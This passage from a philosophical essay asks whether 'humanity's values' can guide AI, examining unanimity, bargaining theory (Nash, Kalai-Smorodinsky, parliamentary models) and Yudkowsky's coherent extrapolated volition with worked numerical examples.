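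### How quickly unanimity disappears

Adding a person to the group can remove comparisons from the unanimity ordering but can never add one. If two people have exactly opposite rankings, no comparisons remain. *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* proves that combining complete rankings can produce any pattern of gaps, and that doing so never requires more rankings than there are options.

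Suppose that people form their views independently and that each has a 0.999 probability of preferring A to B. The probability that *n* people all prefer A is 0.999ⁿ, which falls quickly:

| Number of people | Chance that everyone prefers A to B |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |
| 20,000 | 0.0000002% |

Eight billion people would have a 50% chance of all agreeing only if each person's chance of dissenting were about one in 11.5 billion.

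People share a biology and much of their information, so their views are not fully independent, and unanimity is more likely than the table suggests. But if one living person in a thousand prefers B, there are eight million dissenters, however they came to their views, and a single dissenter is enough to remove the comparison. Even the verdict against Plague may not be unanimous, since the sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to hasten an apocalypse.

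Strict unanimity also fails to support some of the most ordinary uses of the phrase. Under this definition, slavery does not violate humanity's values as long as one slaveholder wants to keep it. Sen pointed out in 1970 that a society in which some people starve while others live in luxury can pass the economists' unanimity test, because any change that helped the starving would make the rich worse off. The economists Boadway and Bruce (1984) accept the unanimity condition itself and say the problem is that rankings based on it alone are incomplete.

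### Lowering the bar

A natural fix is to accept near-unanimity. Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit agree that no acceptable rule will produce a complete social ranking, and propose that AI systems follow a partial one, containing only the comparisons that society generally agrees on. By their definition, an AI system violates social alignment if it acts against one of these comparisons. They think people generally agree, for example, that it is good to save lives and wrong to discriminate against minorities, even if a small fraction disagrees. They also expect agreement to shrink as the group grows from a club to a country to the world.

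Someone then has to decide how small the fraction must be. If 96 percent of people prefer A to B, a 95 percent threshold ranks A above B and a 97 percent threshold doesn't, and nothing in the meaning of "humanity's values" favors one threshold over the other. The choice hardly matters for Plague, because almost everyone would reject it and any threshold short of unanimity would be met, but it does matter when a modest minority dissents, as on many of the questions people argue about. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition has its own rule for how much agreement is enough.

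A high threshold can also be unjust. One percent of humanity is 80 million people. If everyone else wanted to divide up those people's land, a 99 percent rule would make the theft one of humanity's values. Under strict unanimity, the victims could at least block it.

Cycles can also return, since even a rule that requires 99 percent support can produce one when there are 100 options. If a machine moved through such a cycle one option at a time, 99 percent of people would support each move, but after 99 moves, 99 percent would prefer to be back where they started. Real preferences are unlikely to line up this way, but only strict unanimity rules out cycles for any number of options.

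Where society is divided, Korinek and Balwit look to rights, which protect certain freedoms and leave other choices open. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, an essay on social choice and AI, objects that rights can conflict with unanimous preferences, as Sen proved in 1970. His example involves a single copy of a scandalous novel. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbor read it. The neighbor would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book, then the neighbor reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above the prude reading it. Yet both men would rather the prude read it than the neighbor.

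### Agreeing for different reasons

The prude and his neighbor agree about who should read the book, but for opposite reasons. Rankings don't include people's reasons, so people can be unanimous without sharing any of the values behind their choice.

Political philosophers have often welcomed agreement of this kind. Rawls hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which citizens with different religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice for their own reasons. Jacques Maritain told a story about a UNESCO meeting in the late 1940s, when the United Nations was preparing its declaration of human rights. The participants had violently opposed ideologies, and when someone was astonished that they had agreed on a list of rights, they replied that they agreed as long as nobody asked them why.

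The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found something similar in courts. Judges may agree that an employer dismissed a worker unlawfully even though they have different theories of employment law, or no theory. He called such results *incompletely theorized agreements*. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests a way to collect them for AI. People would choose the principles they want a language model to follow, and the model would generate difficult cases in which those principles apply. When people who chose different principles gave the same answer to a case, the model could use that answer as a precedent and reason from it by analogy.

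People probably agree more widely on conclusions than on fundamental values, but agreement on conclusions is harder to extend to new cases. Some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, some because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and some because rights protect people's welfare. All of them oppose murder, but they may disagree about whether a doctor may help a dying patient end her life, and a machine couldn't work out what to do in that case from their shared opposition to murder. A powerful system would often face unfamiliar cases like this, because strong optimization favors unusual options.

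Michael Walzer's distinction between thin and thick morality helps explain the difficulty. In 1989 people all over the world saw marchers in Prague carrying signs that read "Truth" and "Justice", and understood them at once. The marchers wanted an end to lies and arbitrary arrests, a thin sense of justice that nearly everyone recognizes. If they had gone on to discuss how to pay for hospitals, they would have needed a thick account of justice, full of detail from their own history, and many of their admirers abroad would have disagreed with it. Walzer thought that thick moralities come first and that thin morality is what we notice when they happen to coincide, so it would be a mistake to treat thin morality as a complete set of values that everyone already holds.

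### Fair principles instead of true ones

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel applies Rawls's idea to AI. He argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they could not expect to convince everyone else with evidence and reasoning. Building that theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose one group's values on the rest. He recommends looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair.

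Human rights are his most promising example of a global consensus, with defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But he sees a trade-off between how widely people support a right and how much guidance it gives a machine. Rights not to be harmed have wide support, but they only rule out certain actions. Rights to food, health care and education would give a machine goals to pursue, but far fewer people endorse them in practice.

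Gabriel is also cautious about the many published codes of AI ethics. Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 such documents in 2019. More came from companies than from any other source, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. The review found that the documents were converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. However, their definitions of these principles and their guidance on applying them differed widely. Two developers can both promise fairness when one means an unbiased procedure and the other means an equal share of the benefits. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that conflicts of value should be visible when people deliberate, which is a good reason to be suspicious of wording that everyone can accept.

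Gabriel suggests that if people agree on too little, we could hold votes, or use Rawls's *veil of ignorance* and ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. He expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe, and probably to remain under some human control. They might also insist that it benefit the worst-off.

He later developed this approach with Geoff Keeling in *A Matter of Principle* (2025). They argue that the aims of following human intentions and of being helpful, honest and harmless neither give an AI system enough guidance nor justify its behavior to the people it affects. They propose to align AI with principles that result from a fair process, and they expect this process to produce a complete set of principles suited to each context, which overlap alone could never do. But the answers then come from the process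 rather than from people's shared values, so the proposal faces Großmann's objection that someone must define what makes a process fair.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favor negotiated standards, but want different ones for different roles, so that no single system has to serve humanity as a whole. Their approach would suit a world with many specialized systems better than one with a single superintelligence.

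A principle can be fair without expressing anyone's values. Two sisters who both want the front seat may agree to toss a coin, though neither cares about coins and each still wants the seat. So Gabriel may be right about what AI should follow even if "humanity's values" has no definite meaning.

### Agreement that rests on opposite reasons

Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that some unanimous preferences deserve no weight. He calls unanimity *spurious* when people share a preference but not their reasons for it. In his main case, people have opposite beliefs and opposite values, and the two differences cancel out.

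Suppose Ana and Ben must decide whether humanity should settle Mars, and the decision will eventually lead to either Large or Dwindle. Ana thinks settlers would probably start a long expansion, while Ben thinks the effort would probably exhaust people's enthusiasm for having children.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of Large if people settle Mars | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of Large if they stay on Earth | 20% | 80% |
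| Value of Large | 10 | 3 |
| Value of Dwindle | 2 | 5 |
| Expected value of settling | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Expected value of staying | 3.6 | 3.4 |

Ana and Ben both want to settle Mars, but each expects it to bring about the future that the other would like less. If they shared the same estimates, they would stop agreeing, because Ana would want whichever choice made Large more likely and Ben would want the other. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, two people agree spuriously in this way on infinitely many choices if their probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

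Mongin argues that the problem can remain even when everyone knows the facts. In his example, everyone in a poor country knows that a new bridge to its richer neighbor will destroy the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. Cynics want the old ways to disappear but would rather the poor stayed as they are. Sentimentalists want to help the poor but would rather keep the old ways. Both groups support the bridge because each cares more about the effect it likes than the one it dislikes. Mongin thinks that an impartial observer still has no reason to endorse the bridge, since the two groups support it for opposite reasons.

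The bridge example is less convincing than the case of Ana and Ben. One of them will be disappointed by what happens on Mars, but the cynics and the sentimentalists will both get what they expected and prefer it to having no bridge. Many peace treaties work the same way. Mongin's definition of spurious unanimity also covers more cases than his argument, which depends on conflicting reasons. Ana may oppose Plague because it would prevent Large, and Ben because of the suffering. Both reasons count against Plague, so we can still treat its rejection as a value they share.

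Mongin considers a stricter principle, which would accept a unanimous preference only when people agree about both the probabilities and the values behind it. He rejects it because even agreement about probabilities can mislead. In one example, one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each privately draw a ball and put it back, and an observer asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is probably even. Someone who drew a white ball will think the other person probably drew a black one, making the total one, and will answer no. Someone who drew a black ball will expect a total of zero, which is even, and will answer yes. If both answer no, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two and their unanimous opinion is wrong. The two people would see this if they compared answers, so the example shows a risk of polling people who have not talked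 to one another.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) instead applies the unanimity condition only where people share the same tastes, and lets society keep a range of probabilities rather than settle on one. The resulting collective preference may have to leave some options unranked. Protecting the unanimity ordering from spurious agreement therefore tends to leave it with even fewer comparisons between options.

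### What overlap settles

Near-unanimous agreement gives the firmest support to judgments against catastrophe. People who want very different things for their families, religions or countries mostly need the world to survive to get any of them. Most people can see that Plague would ruin their plans without sharing a theory of the good life.

Choosing between good futures is much harder. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that public deliberation about AI must go beyond ranking risks and ask which human capacities AI should cultivate and what kinds of well-being it should promote. It also acknowledges that communities have different conceptions of the good life, so their values are likely to stop overlapping on these questions. Some of these disagreements may be resolved. Sen distinguishes *assertive* incompleteness, which remains when people have finished reasoning, from *tentative* incompleteness,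 which more information or thought could remove. Nobody knows how many of humanity's disagreements are tentative.

A defender can reply that the phrase was only meant to cover this much. People say that genocide violates humanity's values, but hardly anyone says that humanity's values favor a population of fifty billion. "Safe to drink" excludes bleach but applies to both tea and water, and nobody calls it meaningless for that reason. Gabriel similarly distinguishes minimalist alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from maximalist alignment, which aims at the best scheme.

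This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the phrase refers to nothing. It gives "humanity's values" a definite core meaning with unclear boundaries, as many useful phrases have. But anyone who gives this reply also concedes that humanity's values don't rank Large against Steady, which is most of what the critic set out to show. Gabriel thinks we may eventually need more than minimalist alignment, because a system can be safe and still fall far short of what people want. A superintelligence told only to avoid what nearly everyone rejects would still affect which of the remaining futures came about, even if it did nothing.

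People may also agree that some ways of settling their differences are worse than others. If Ana, Ben and Chloe expected a struggle over the machine to end in something like Plague, all three would prefer any peaceful settlement to a struggle. They would still have to negotiate whether to settle on Large, Steady, Dwindle or some mixture.

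## Whether bargaining yields a single answer

Ana, Ben and Chloe all want to avoid a struggle over the machine, so each has a reason to make a deal. Some defenders of a definite answer say humanity's values are the terms of such a deal. They need a theory of bargaining to work out the terms, because when one deal would benefit everyone, many others usually would too.

### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. They can agree on any of a range of deals, or on a lottery between deals. What each of them gets if they don't agree is called the *disagreement point*. Nash looked for a rule that would select one deal in every such situation. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions he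 imposed:

- *Scale invariance.* Rescaling a person's utilities, for example by doubling them all, makes no difference to the deal.
- *Pareto optimality.* No other available deal is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- *Symmetry.* If the two parties are in identical positions, they do equally well.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Removing a deal that the rule would not have selected doesn't change which deal it selects.

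The last condition shares a name with one of Arrow's but is different. Arrow's condition concerns what happens when people's preferences change, and Nash's concerns what happens when the list of options shrinks. Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four conditions. It selects the deal with the largest product of gains,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ is the first person's utility from the deal and *d*₁ is that person's utility at the disagreement point.

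The proof starts with the deal that has the largest product and rescales both people's utilities so that this deal is worth 1 to each of them and the disagreement point is worth 0. If another available deal had utilities that added up to more than 2, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and otherwise the first one would have a product above 1, but the largest product is 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no total exceeds 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require the rule to select from this set the deal worth 1 to each person. That deal is still available when the extra deals are removed, so independence requires the rule to select it again.

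Scale invariance means that the rule does not depend on the comparisons between people that made it so hard to add up their utilities. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack trade some of their belongings. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but we can't conclude that Bill did better, because each man's gain is measured on his own scale.

### Dividing 100 units

Suppose A and B can divide 100 units, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. A's utility equals A's share, *x*. B's utility is the square root of B's share, √(100 − *x*), so each extra unit matters less to B than the one before. Nash's solution maximizes *x*√(100 − *x*), which gives A 66.7 units and B 33.3. If B's utility also equaled B's share, each would get 50. B gets less because B is more averse to risk and would rather have 26 units for certain than a 50 percent chance of all 100.

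Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain. A's maximum utility is 100 and B's is 10. If A receives 61.8 units, each has 61.8 percent of their maximum. Equal-range normalization, which scales each person's utility from 0 to 1 before adding them, gives A 75 units.

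Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's independence condition with *monotonicity*. Roughly, this means that if new options let one person get more than before at every level of the other's utility, that person shouldn't end up worse off. Nash's solution violates this condition. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 0 without a deal, and each has a favorite option worth 1 to them and nothing to the other. The only compromise is worth 0.75 to each, and both Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's select it. Then an option worth 1 to Ana and 0.7 to Ben becomes available. For any level of Ana's utility above zero, a lottery can now give Ben more than he could get before. But Nash's solution selects the new option, which leaves Ben with only 0.7. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution selects a lottery worth about 0.77 to each of them.

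Their solution has a corresponding weakness. If A can't take more than 70 of the 100 units, Nash's solution still gives A 66.7, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's reduces A's share from 61.8 to 49.7, even though the cap allows 61.8. This is defensible if people should settle for less when the most they can hope for falls. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that no standard solution can satisfy both independence and monotonicity. Both conditions are attractive, and it is hard to see how the meaning of "humanity's values" could favor one of them.

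### What happens if there is no deal

The disagreement point can make more difference than the choice between these two solutions. If B would keep 36 units without a deal and A would get nothing, Nash's solution gives A only 34.2 units. The table shows A's share for this and several other disagreement points:

| If A and B don't agree | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gets anything | 66.7 | 61.8 |
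| A keeps 36 units and B gets nothing | 78.7 | 75.6 |
| B keeps 36 units and A gets nothing | 34.2 | 34.0 |
| A coin toss gives one of them everything | 63.1 | 63.0 |
| Each keeps 50 units | 50.0 | 50.0 |

In each row, the two solutions are within five units of each other. Changing the disagreement point moves A's share by more than 40 units, even though neither person's preferences change between rows.

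The same thing happens to Ana, Ben and Chloe. With three people, Nash's solution multiplies three gains. If they get Plague when they fail to agree, the product is 120 for Large, 80 for Steady and 10 for Dwindle, and no lottery does better than Large. Other disagreement points give other results:

| If Ana, Ben and Chloe don't agree | Nash's solution |
|---|---|
| Plague happens | Large |
| Steady happens | Steady |
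| Dwindle happens | Dwindle |
| One of them, chosen at random, decides | A one-in-three chance each of Large, Steady and Dwindle |
| Each is as badly off as in their least favorite of Large, Steady and Dwindle | A 27% chance of Large and a 73% chance of Steady |

When Steady is the disagreement point, Chloe already has her favorite and no reason to accept anything else. Ben is in the same position when the disagreement point is Dwindle. When it is Plague, Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, extended to three people, selects a lottery with a 60 percent chance of Large and 20 percent each of Steady and Dwindle, rather than Large itself. This lottery gives everyone 72 percent of the utility of their favorite.

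In a wage dispute, both sides can usually find out what will happen if talks fail. Humanity as a whole is not in talks about a superintelligence, so it has no obvious disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) met the same difficulty in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, when they applied Nash's solution to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They imagined the theories bargaining over what the person should do. Because this bargaining is only a metaphor, there is no obvious fact about what would happen if it failed. They considered several disagreement points and found none uniquely compelling.

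The status quo is the simplest fallback if humanity reaches no agreement, but it favors people who like things as they are, and it would not last long once someone could build a superintelligence. Equal shares of the world's resources would look fairer, but they favor people whose goals resources can buy. They would hardly help someone who wants nobody anywhere to have more children. Present power is probably the best guide to what would happen without an agreement, but using it would give a bigger say to whoever owned the most data centers or commanded the biggest army. The last option is a *random dictator*, where a lottery picks one person who gets everything they want. This option treats everyone equally and has had the most influence on proposals for AI.

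### Delegates in an imaginary parliament

The random dictator entered the discussion through the *parliamentary model*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed with Toby Ord to handle moral uncertainty. Someone who gives one moral theory a 60 percent chance of being true and another 40 percent imagines a parliament where delegates are divided between the theories in those proportions. The delegates bargain and then vote. Bostrom published a short summary in 2009, and *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reposted it and called the model under-specified.

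Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, supplied more detail. A simple majority vote would give 51 percent of the delegates complete control, so they propose that the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a small minority then has something to bargain with, because the other delegates want to lower the chance that the minority's favorite wins. In fact no lottery is held, and the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would realize this, but the delegates are imaginary, so they can be assumed to believe in the lottery.

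Newberry and Ord describe the model as a family of possible solutions, which differ in their voting methods and in how they group decisions into motions. They suggest that specifying the model fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. Using a parliament to settle what "humanity's values" means would therefore require settling a large part of political philosophy first.

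Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much the grouping of decisions can matter. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She divides her confidence equally between two theories, which score the four combinations as follows:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10 and −10 | 9 and 9 |
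| Help homeless people | −9 and −9 | −10 and 10 |

The money matters most on the first theory, and the killing matters most on the second. If Jenny applies Nash's solution to the two decisions separately, she tosses a fair coin for each, and the expected score is 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one decision, she lets two people die and reduces extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories.

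This is a serious problem for someone who wants practical advice, since nobody can consider every decision in their life at once. A definition of "humanity's values" is less affected, because one way of grouping decisions stands out, which is to treat the whole future as a single decision. The example of Ana, Ben and Chloe does this, even though nobody could carry out that negotiation in practice.

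### One percent who want to do harm

Arbital suggests that coherent extrapolated volition could handle disagreement with a parliament of this kind, whose delegates would represent people instead of theories. One attraction is that a few people who care intensely about something can prevail over many who hardly care. For example, vegans would not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide whatever they needed.

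Thomas Cederborg found that the same feature gives power to people who want to do harm. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he imagines a small number of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates will vote for the worst punishment available unless the other delegates agree to something the fanatics prefer to a small chance of that punishment. Since all the delegates must negotiate as if a lottery will decide, the others have to take that chance seriously, and they agree to a lesser but certain punishment for everyone. The lesser punishment can still be horrific if the AI can think of something far worse.

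Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, which puts it in numbers. Suppose that 1 percent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad for the others as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 to them and getting nothing is worth 0, the random dictator gives them an expected utility of

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

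They would rather get nothing than face this lottery, so they would concede everything if the 1 percent refused any other deal. A smaller group would need a worse threat. One person in a million could win the same concession only if the hell were about a million times as bad as the good future was good. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could create anything that bad, but it would be reckless to assume it couldn't.

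Yudkowsky concluded that this is more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the disagreement point. He added that anyone who might overlook the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition. The last disagreement point in the table for Ana, Ben and Chloe, which assumes that each person gets the worst of the outcomes that people could reasonably bargain for, would not help either. If even one person's favorite outcome is a hell for everyone else, that hell becomes the others' disagreement point.

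Removing the imaginary lottery would protect the 99 percent from the fanatics, but, as Cederborg points out, it would also let any solid majority do whatever it liked to everyone else. He proposes instead that the AI ignore a preference about a particular person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of the AI taking it into account. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' wish to punish heretics.

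This would be a sensible safeguard, but it leaves some hard cases. A fanatic who believes that suffering will save heretics' souls may be sincerely concerned for their well-being. Ben's wish that people stop having children is about people in general rather than any particular person. Someone has to decide which preferences to exclude, and most people would agree about torture but not about every case.

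### Moral trade and threats

Bargains work best when people care about different things. Suppose Ana gives money to a fertility charity, and Ben gives the same amount to a contraception charity. Their donations cancel out. If they both gave instead to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, each would think the world had improved. Kaczmarek and colleagues give numbers for a similar case, in which a single donor is torn between the two views. Giving all the money to one side's preferred charity would score 10 for that side and −10 for the other. Splitting the money would score 0 for both, and giving it all to mosquito nets would score 3 for both. Ord has argued that people with different moral views should look for agreements like this, which he calls *moral trade*.

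William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider moral trade on a much larger scale in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia, while a small group wants to create as much well-being as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, giving each side nearly everything it wanted. Differences in patience, attitudes to risk, or the places they care about could also allow groups to trade. Sometimes groups could share the same resources. If one valued only bliss and another only wisdom, they might create a society whose members had both.

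Deals this good would also make it less important to find the right bargaining solution. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of Nash's solution that gives the two parties different weights, such as 60 and 40 percent. In their example, the parties can either accept a compromise that gives each of them 70 percent of what it could hope for, or let one party have everything and the other nothing. The solution selects the compromise whenever the first party's weight is between 30 and 70 percent. By the same calculation, it would select a compromise that gave each party 99 percent at any weight between 1 and 99 percent. If people's values were this compatible, even large differences in bargaining power would hardly change the result.

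This is the most promising way to defend the appeal to bargaining, but it works less well for some values. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect little gain from trade between people who always want more resources and have very specific uses for them, because each side does about as well by keeping its own share. Similar views can be especially hard to combine. Two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Ana and Ben could divide the galaxies if Ben objected only to more children on Earth. But if he thinks any new life adds to the world's suffering, every galaxy Ana's descendants settle makes the outcome worse by his values.

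The prospect of deals also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. She may carry out the threat if he refuses, and even if he agrees, he may think the world would have been better without her. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce. They also suspect that people with the right moral views would be less willing to make threats, and so would lose out to people who made them.

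Nash's original theory avoids this problem by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. A superintelligence might enforce a similar rule, but someone would have to specify what counts as a threat. For example, refusing to share food with a starving neighbor is a threat if the neighbor has a right to some of it, but otherwise it is an ordinary refusal to trade. To separate threats from offers, we need to know what each person is entitled to without a deal, which is close to knowing the right disagreement point.

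### Whether a bargain expresses what people value

Even if everyone agreed on a bargaining solution and a disagreement point, the result might not represent "humanity's values", because bargains depend on how strong people's positions are as well as on what they want. A man who hands his wallet to a robber prefers losing it to being shot, but he doesn't value the robber's having it. Nash presented his solution as what each party "should expect to get", and his *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) also derives a solution from a model of the negotiations. In the division of 100 units, B gets only a third because B is more afraid of ending up with nothing, but this doesn't show that A and B together value A's welfare more than B's.

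The argument's second premise is that individuals' values fix humanity's values, but they don't fix the bargain if the disagreement point reflects present power. When B acquires 36 units to fall back on, A's share under Nash's solution drops from 66.7 to 34.2, although neither person's values have changed. The status quo has the same defect as a disagreement point. A defender can avoid it by using a disagreement point that depends only on what people want and what options there are, such as the random dictator, but the random dictator is what makes Cederborg's fanatics so powerful.

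Defenders can reply that a group's "our values" often means a fair compromise. When a couple say "we want to live near the sea", one of them may have preferred the mountains, but they have discussed it and settled on the sea. It would be pedantic to object that only one of them wants it. Philosophers in the social contract tradition go further and use agreement to justify moral and political rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, David Gauthier thought a moral theory was useful only if it could show that each individual has reason to endorse the duties it recommends. Gabriel and Keeling's fair process and the negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor both belong to this tradition.

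Arbital makes the related point that you can help a group even when its members want different things. If two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, you should look for one that both would like. If there isn't one, you can choose a kind that one likes and the other doesn't mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way.

This shows that a machine could help humanity without a complete collective ranking, but not that such a ranking exists. The couple's statement is true because they made a decision, and before that there was no fact about where "we" wanted to live. Humanity has not made any such decision about its future. What people would agree to in a fair negotiation depends on what makes a negotiation fair, and people disagree about that too. A libertarian might want the negotiation to start from the property people own now, an egalitarian from equal shares, and a utilitarian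 from whatever position leads to the most happiness.

People might one day give "humanity's values" a definite meaning by agreeing on a fair bargain. A defender who thinks people would agree about fairness if they were better informed and reasoned better is then relying on that assumption as well as on bargaining.

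## Coherent extrapolated volition as a definition

The third way to give "humanity's values" a definite meaning is to replace people's present values with the ones they would have if they learned more and thought longer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) sets out the best-known version, usually called CEV. Yudkowsky meant it as a goal for a machine, but we can also read it as a definition and test whether it picks out a single set of values.

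### From Fred's request to Fred's volition

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but you know the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses Fred's *volition* to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better. To extrapolate a volition, a machine would start with a detailed model of the person's mind and work out how the person would choose after certain changes. Calling a procedure "extrapolation" doesn't make it a good one. Yudkowsky gives the example of imagining Fred replaced by a potted plant and interpreting the waving of its leaves.

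The diamond is an easy case, because only one of Fred's beliefs has to change. CEV makes four kinds of change:

- *Knew more.* The machine corrects people's factual mistakes, as with the boxes.
- *Thought faster.* This includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought, and prefer it.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.
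- *Had grown up farther together.* People's values develop through contact with others, so the machine models people influencing one another, not each person alone in a padded cell.

The procedure should also consider only those desires that people would want it to consider, and it should be able to rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

The murder example is persuasive because Fred's ideals are kinder than his impulses, but for some people the reverse is true. A young soldier may feel pity for his prisoners and wish he were too tough to feel it. If learning more would not change that wish, becoming the person he wishes he were would make him crueler.

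Yudkowsky proposes three provisional measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when you would refuse a banana if you had one and complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self. The distance is short in Fred's case because he would accept box B at once. A medium-distance volition would take long education and argument to accept, and a long-distance one would be incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that a friend should act only on short-distance volitions, and should defer to Fred if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. He allows a superintelligence to act on longer distances, because one that granted foolish wishes literally could kill the person who made them.

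### Weighing wishes that conflict

People's volitions may still conflict after extrapolation. Yudkowsky says a wish has *coherence* when many people strongly agree on it, their volitions about it are clear and predictable, and there is no strong opposition. Because strength and clarity count as well as numbers, a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent.

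He gives no formula, and the choice of formula can change the result. Suppose we multiply the size of each group by the strength of its preference on a scale from 1 to 10. If the majority's preference has a strength of 2 and the minority's has a strength of 8, the majority leads by 120 to 80. If we then halve the majority's total because its preference is muddled, the minority leads by 80 to 60.

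The machine would also need less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into such a range. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

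This rule seems to suit Ana, Ben and Chloe, since the machine could prevent Plague with modest support but would need much more to bring about Large. However, someone has to decide how narrow a future is. Dwindle includes every way the last generations might live, even though it looks like a single outcome, and we can't work out from people's wishes what share of all possible futures that is.

Two days after setting out these rules, Yudkowsky decided that they belonged in the starting definition only if they did not obstruct later improvements. He had been thinking about a world that people might live in for a long time, but the starting definition is only meant to determine what people would want to replace it with. If every change required broad agreement, the programmers' first attempt would be too hard to replace. For example, people who wanted to abolish the need for compromise would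 first have to compromise about abolishing it.

The starting definition still needs a way to handle disagreement, and Yudkowsky is inconsistent about which one to use. He says that coherence is not simply a majority vote, but elsewhere he expects a majority of extrapolated volitions to decide questions such as whether to give chimpanzees citizenship. The two methods can give opposite answers. In his own example, a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent, who would win a majority vote.

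### When people's wishes don't cohere

If people's wishes depend on decisions that humanity has not yet made, the machine should leave the options open and wait. If there is too much spread and muddle, it should set the problem aside rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky accepts that there may turn out to be nothing that humanity wants in this sense. So his definition allows for the critic's conclusion, as something an extrapolation could discover.

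He does allow a little searching. The programmers could vary how far the machine extrapolates and try two different orders for the steps, but they should give up if neither order produced coherent wishes. They could also switch off a machine whose results they found unacceptable and try another starting point, such as an idealized typical human, though he suggests a limit of about three attempts. Choosing among three results gives the programmers about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen would give them four bits and look more like picking the future they preferred.

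Yudkowsky also guesses that people would want the machine to provide only "emergency first aid" and leave the rest of the future to them. A rough forecast might be enough for that, such as a 99 percent probability that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 percent of people agreeing on some measure. But such a forecast makes sense only if the definition specifies what a perfect extrapolation would be.

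### The later account

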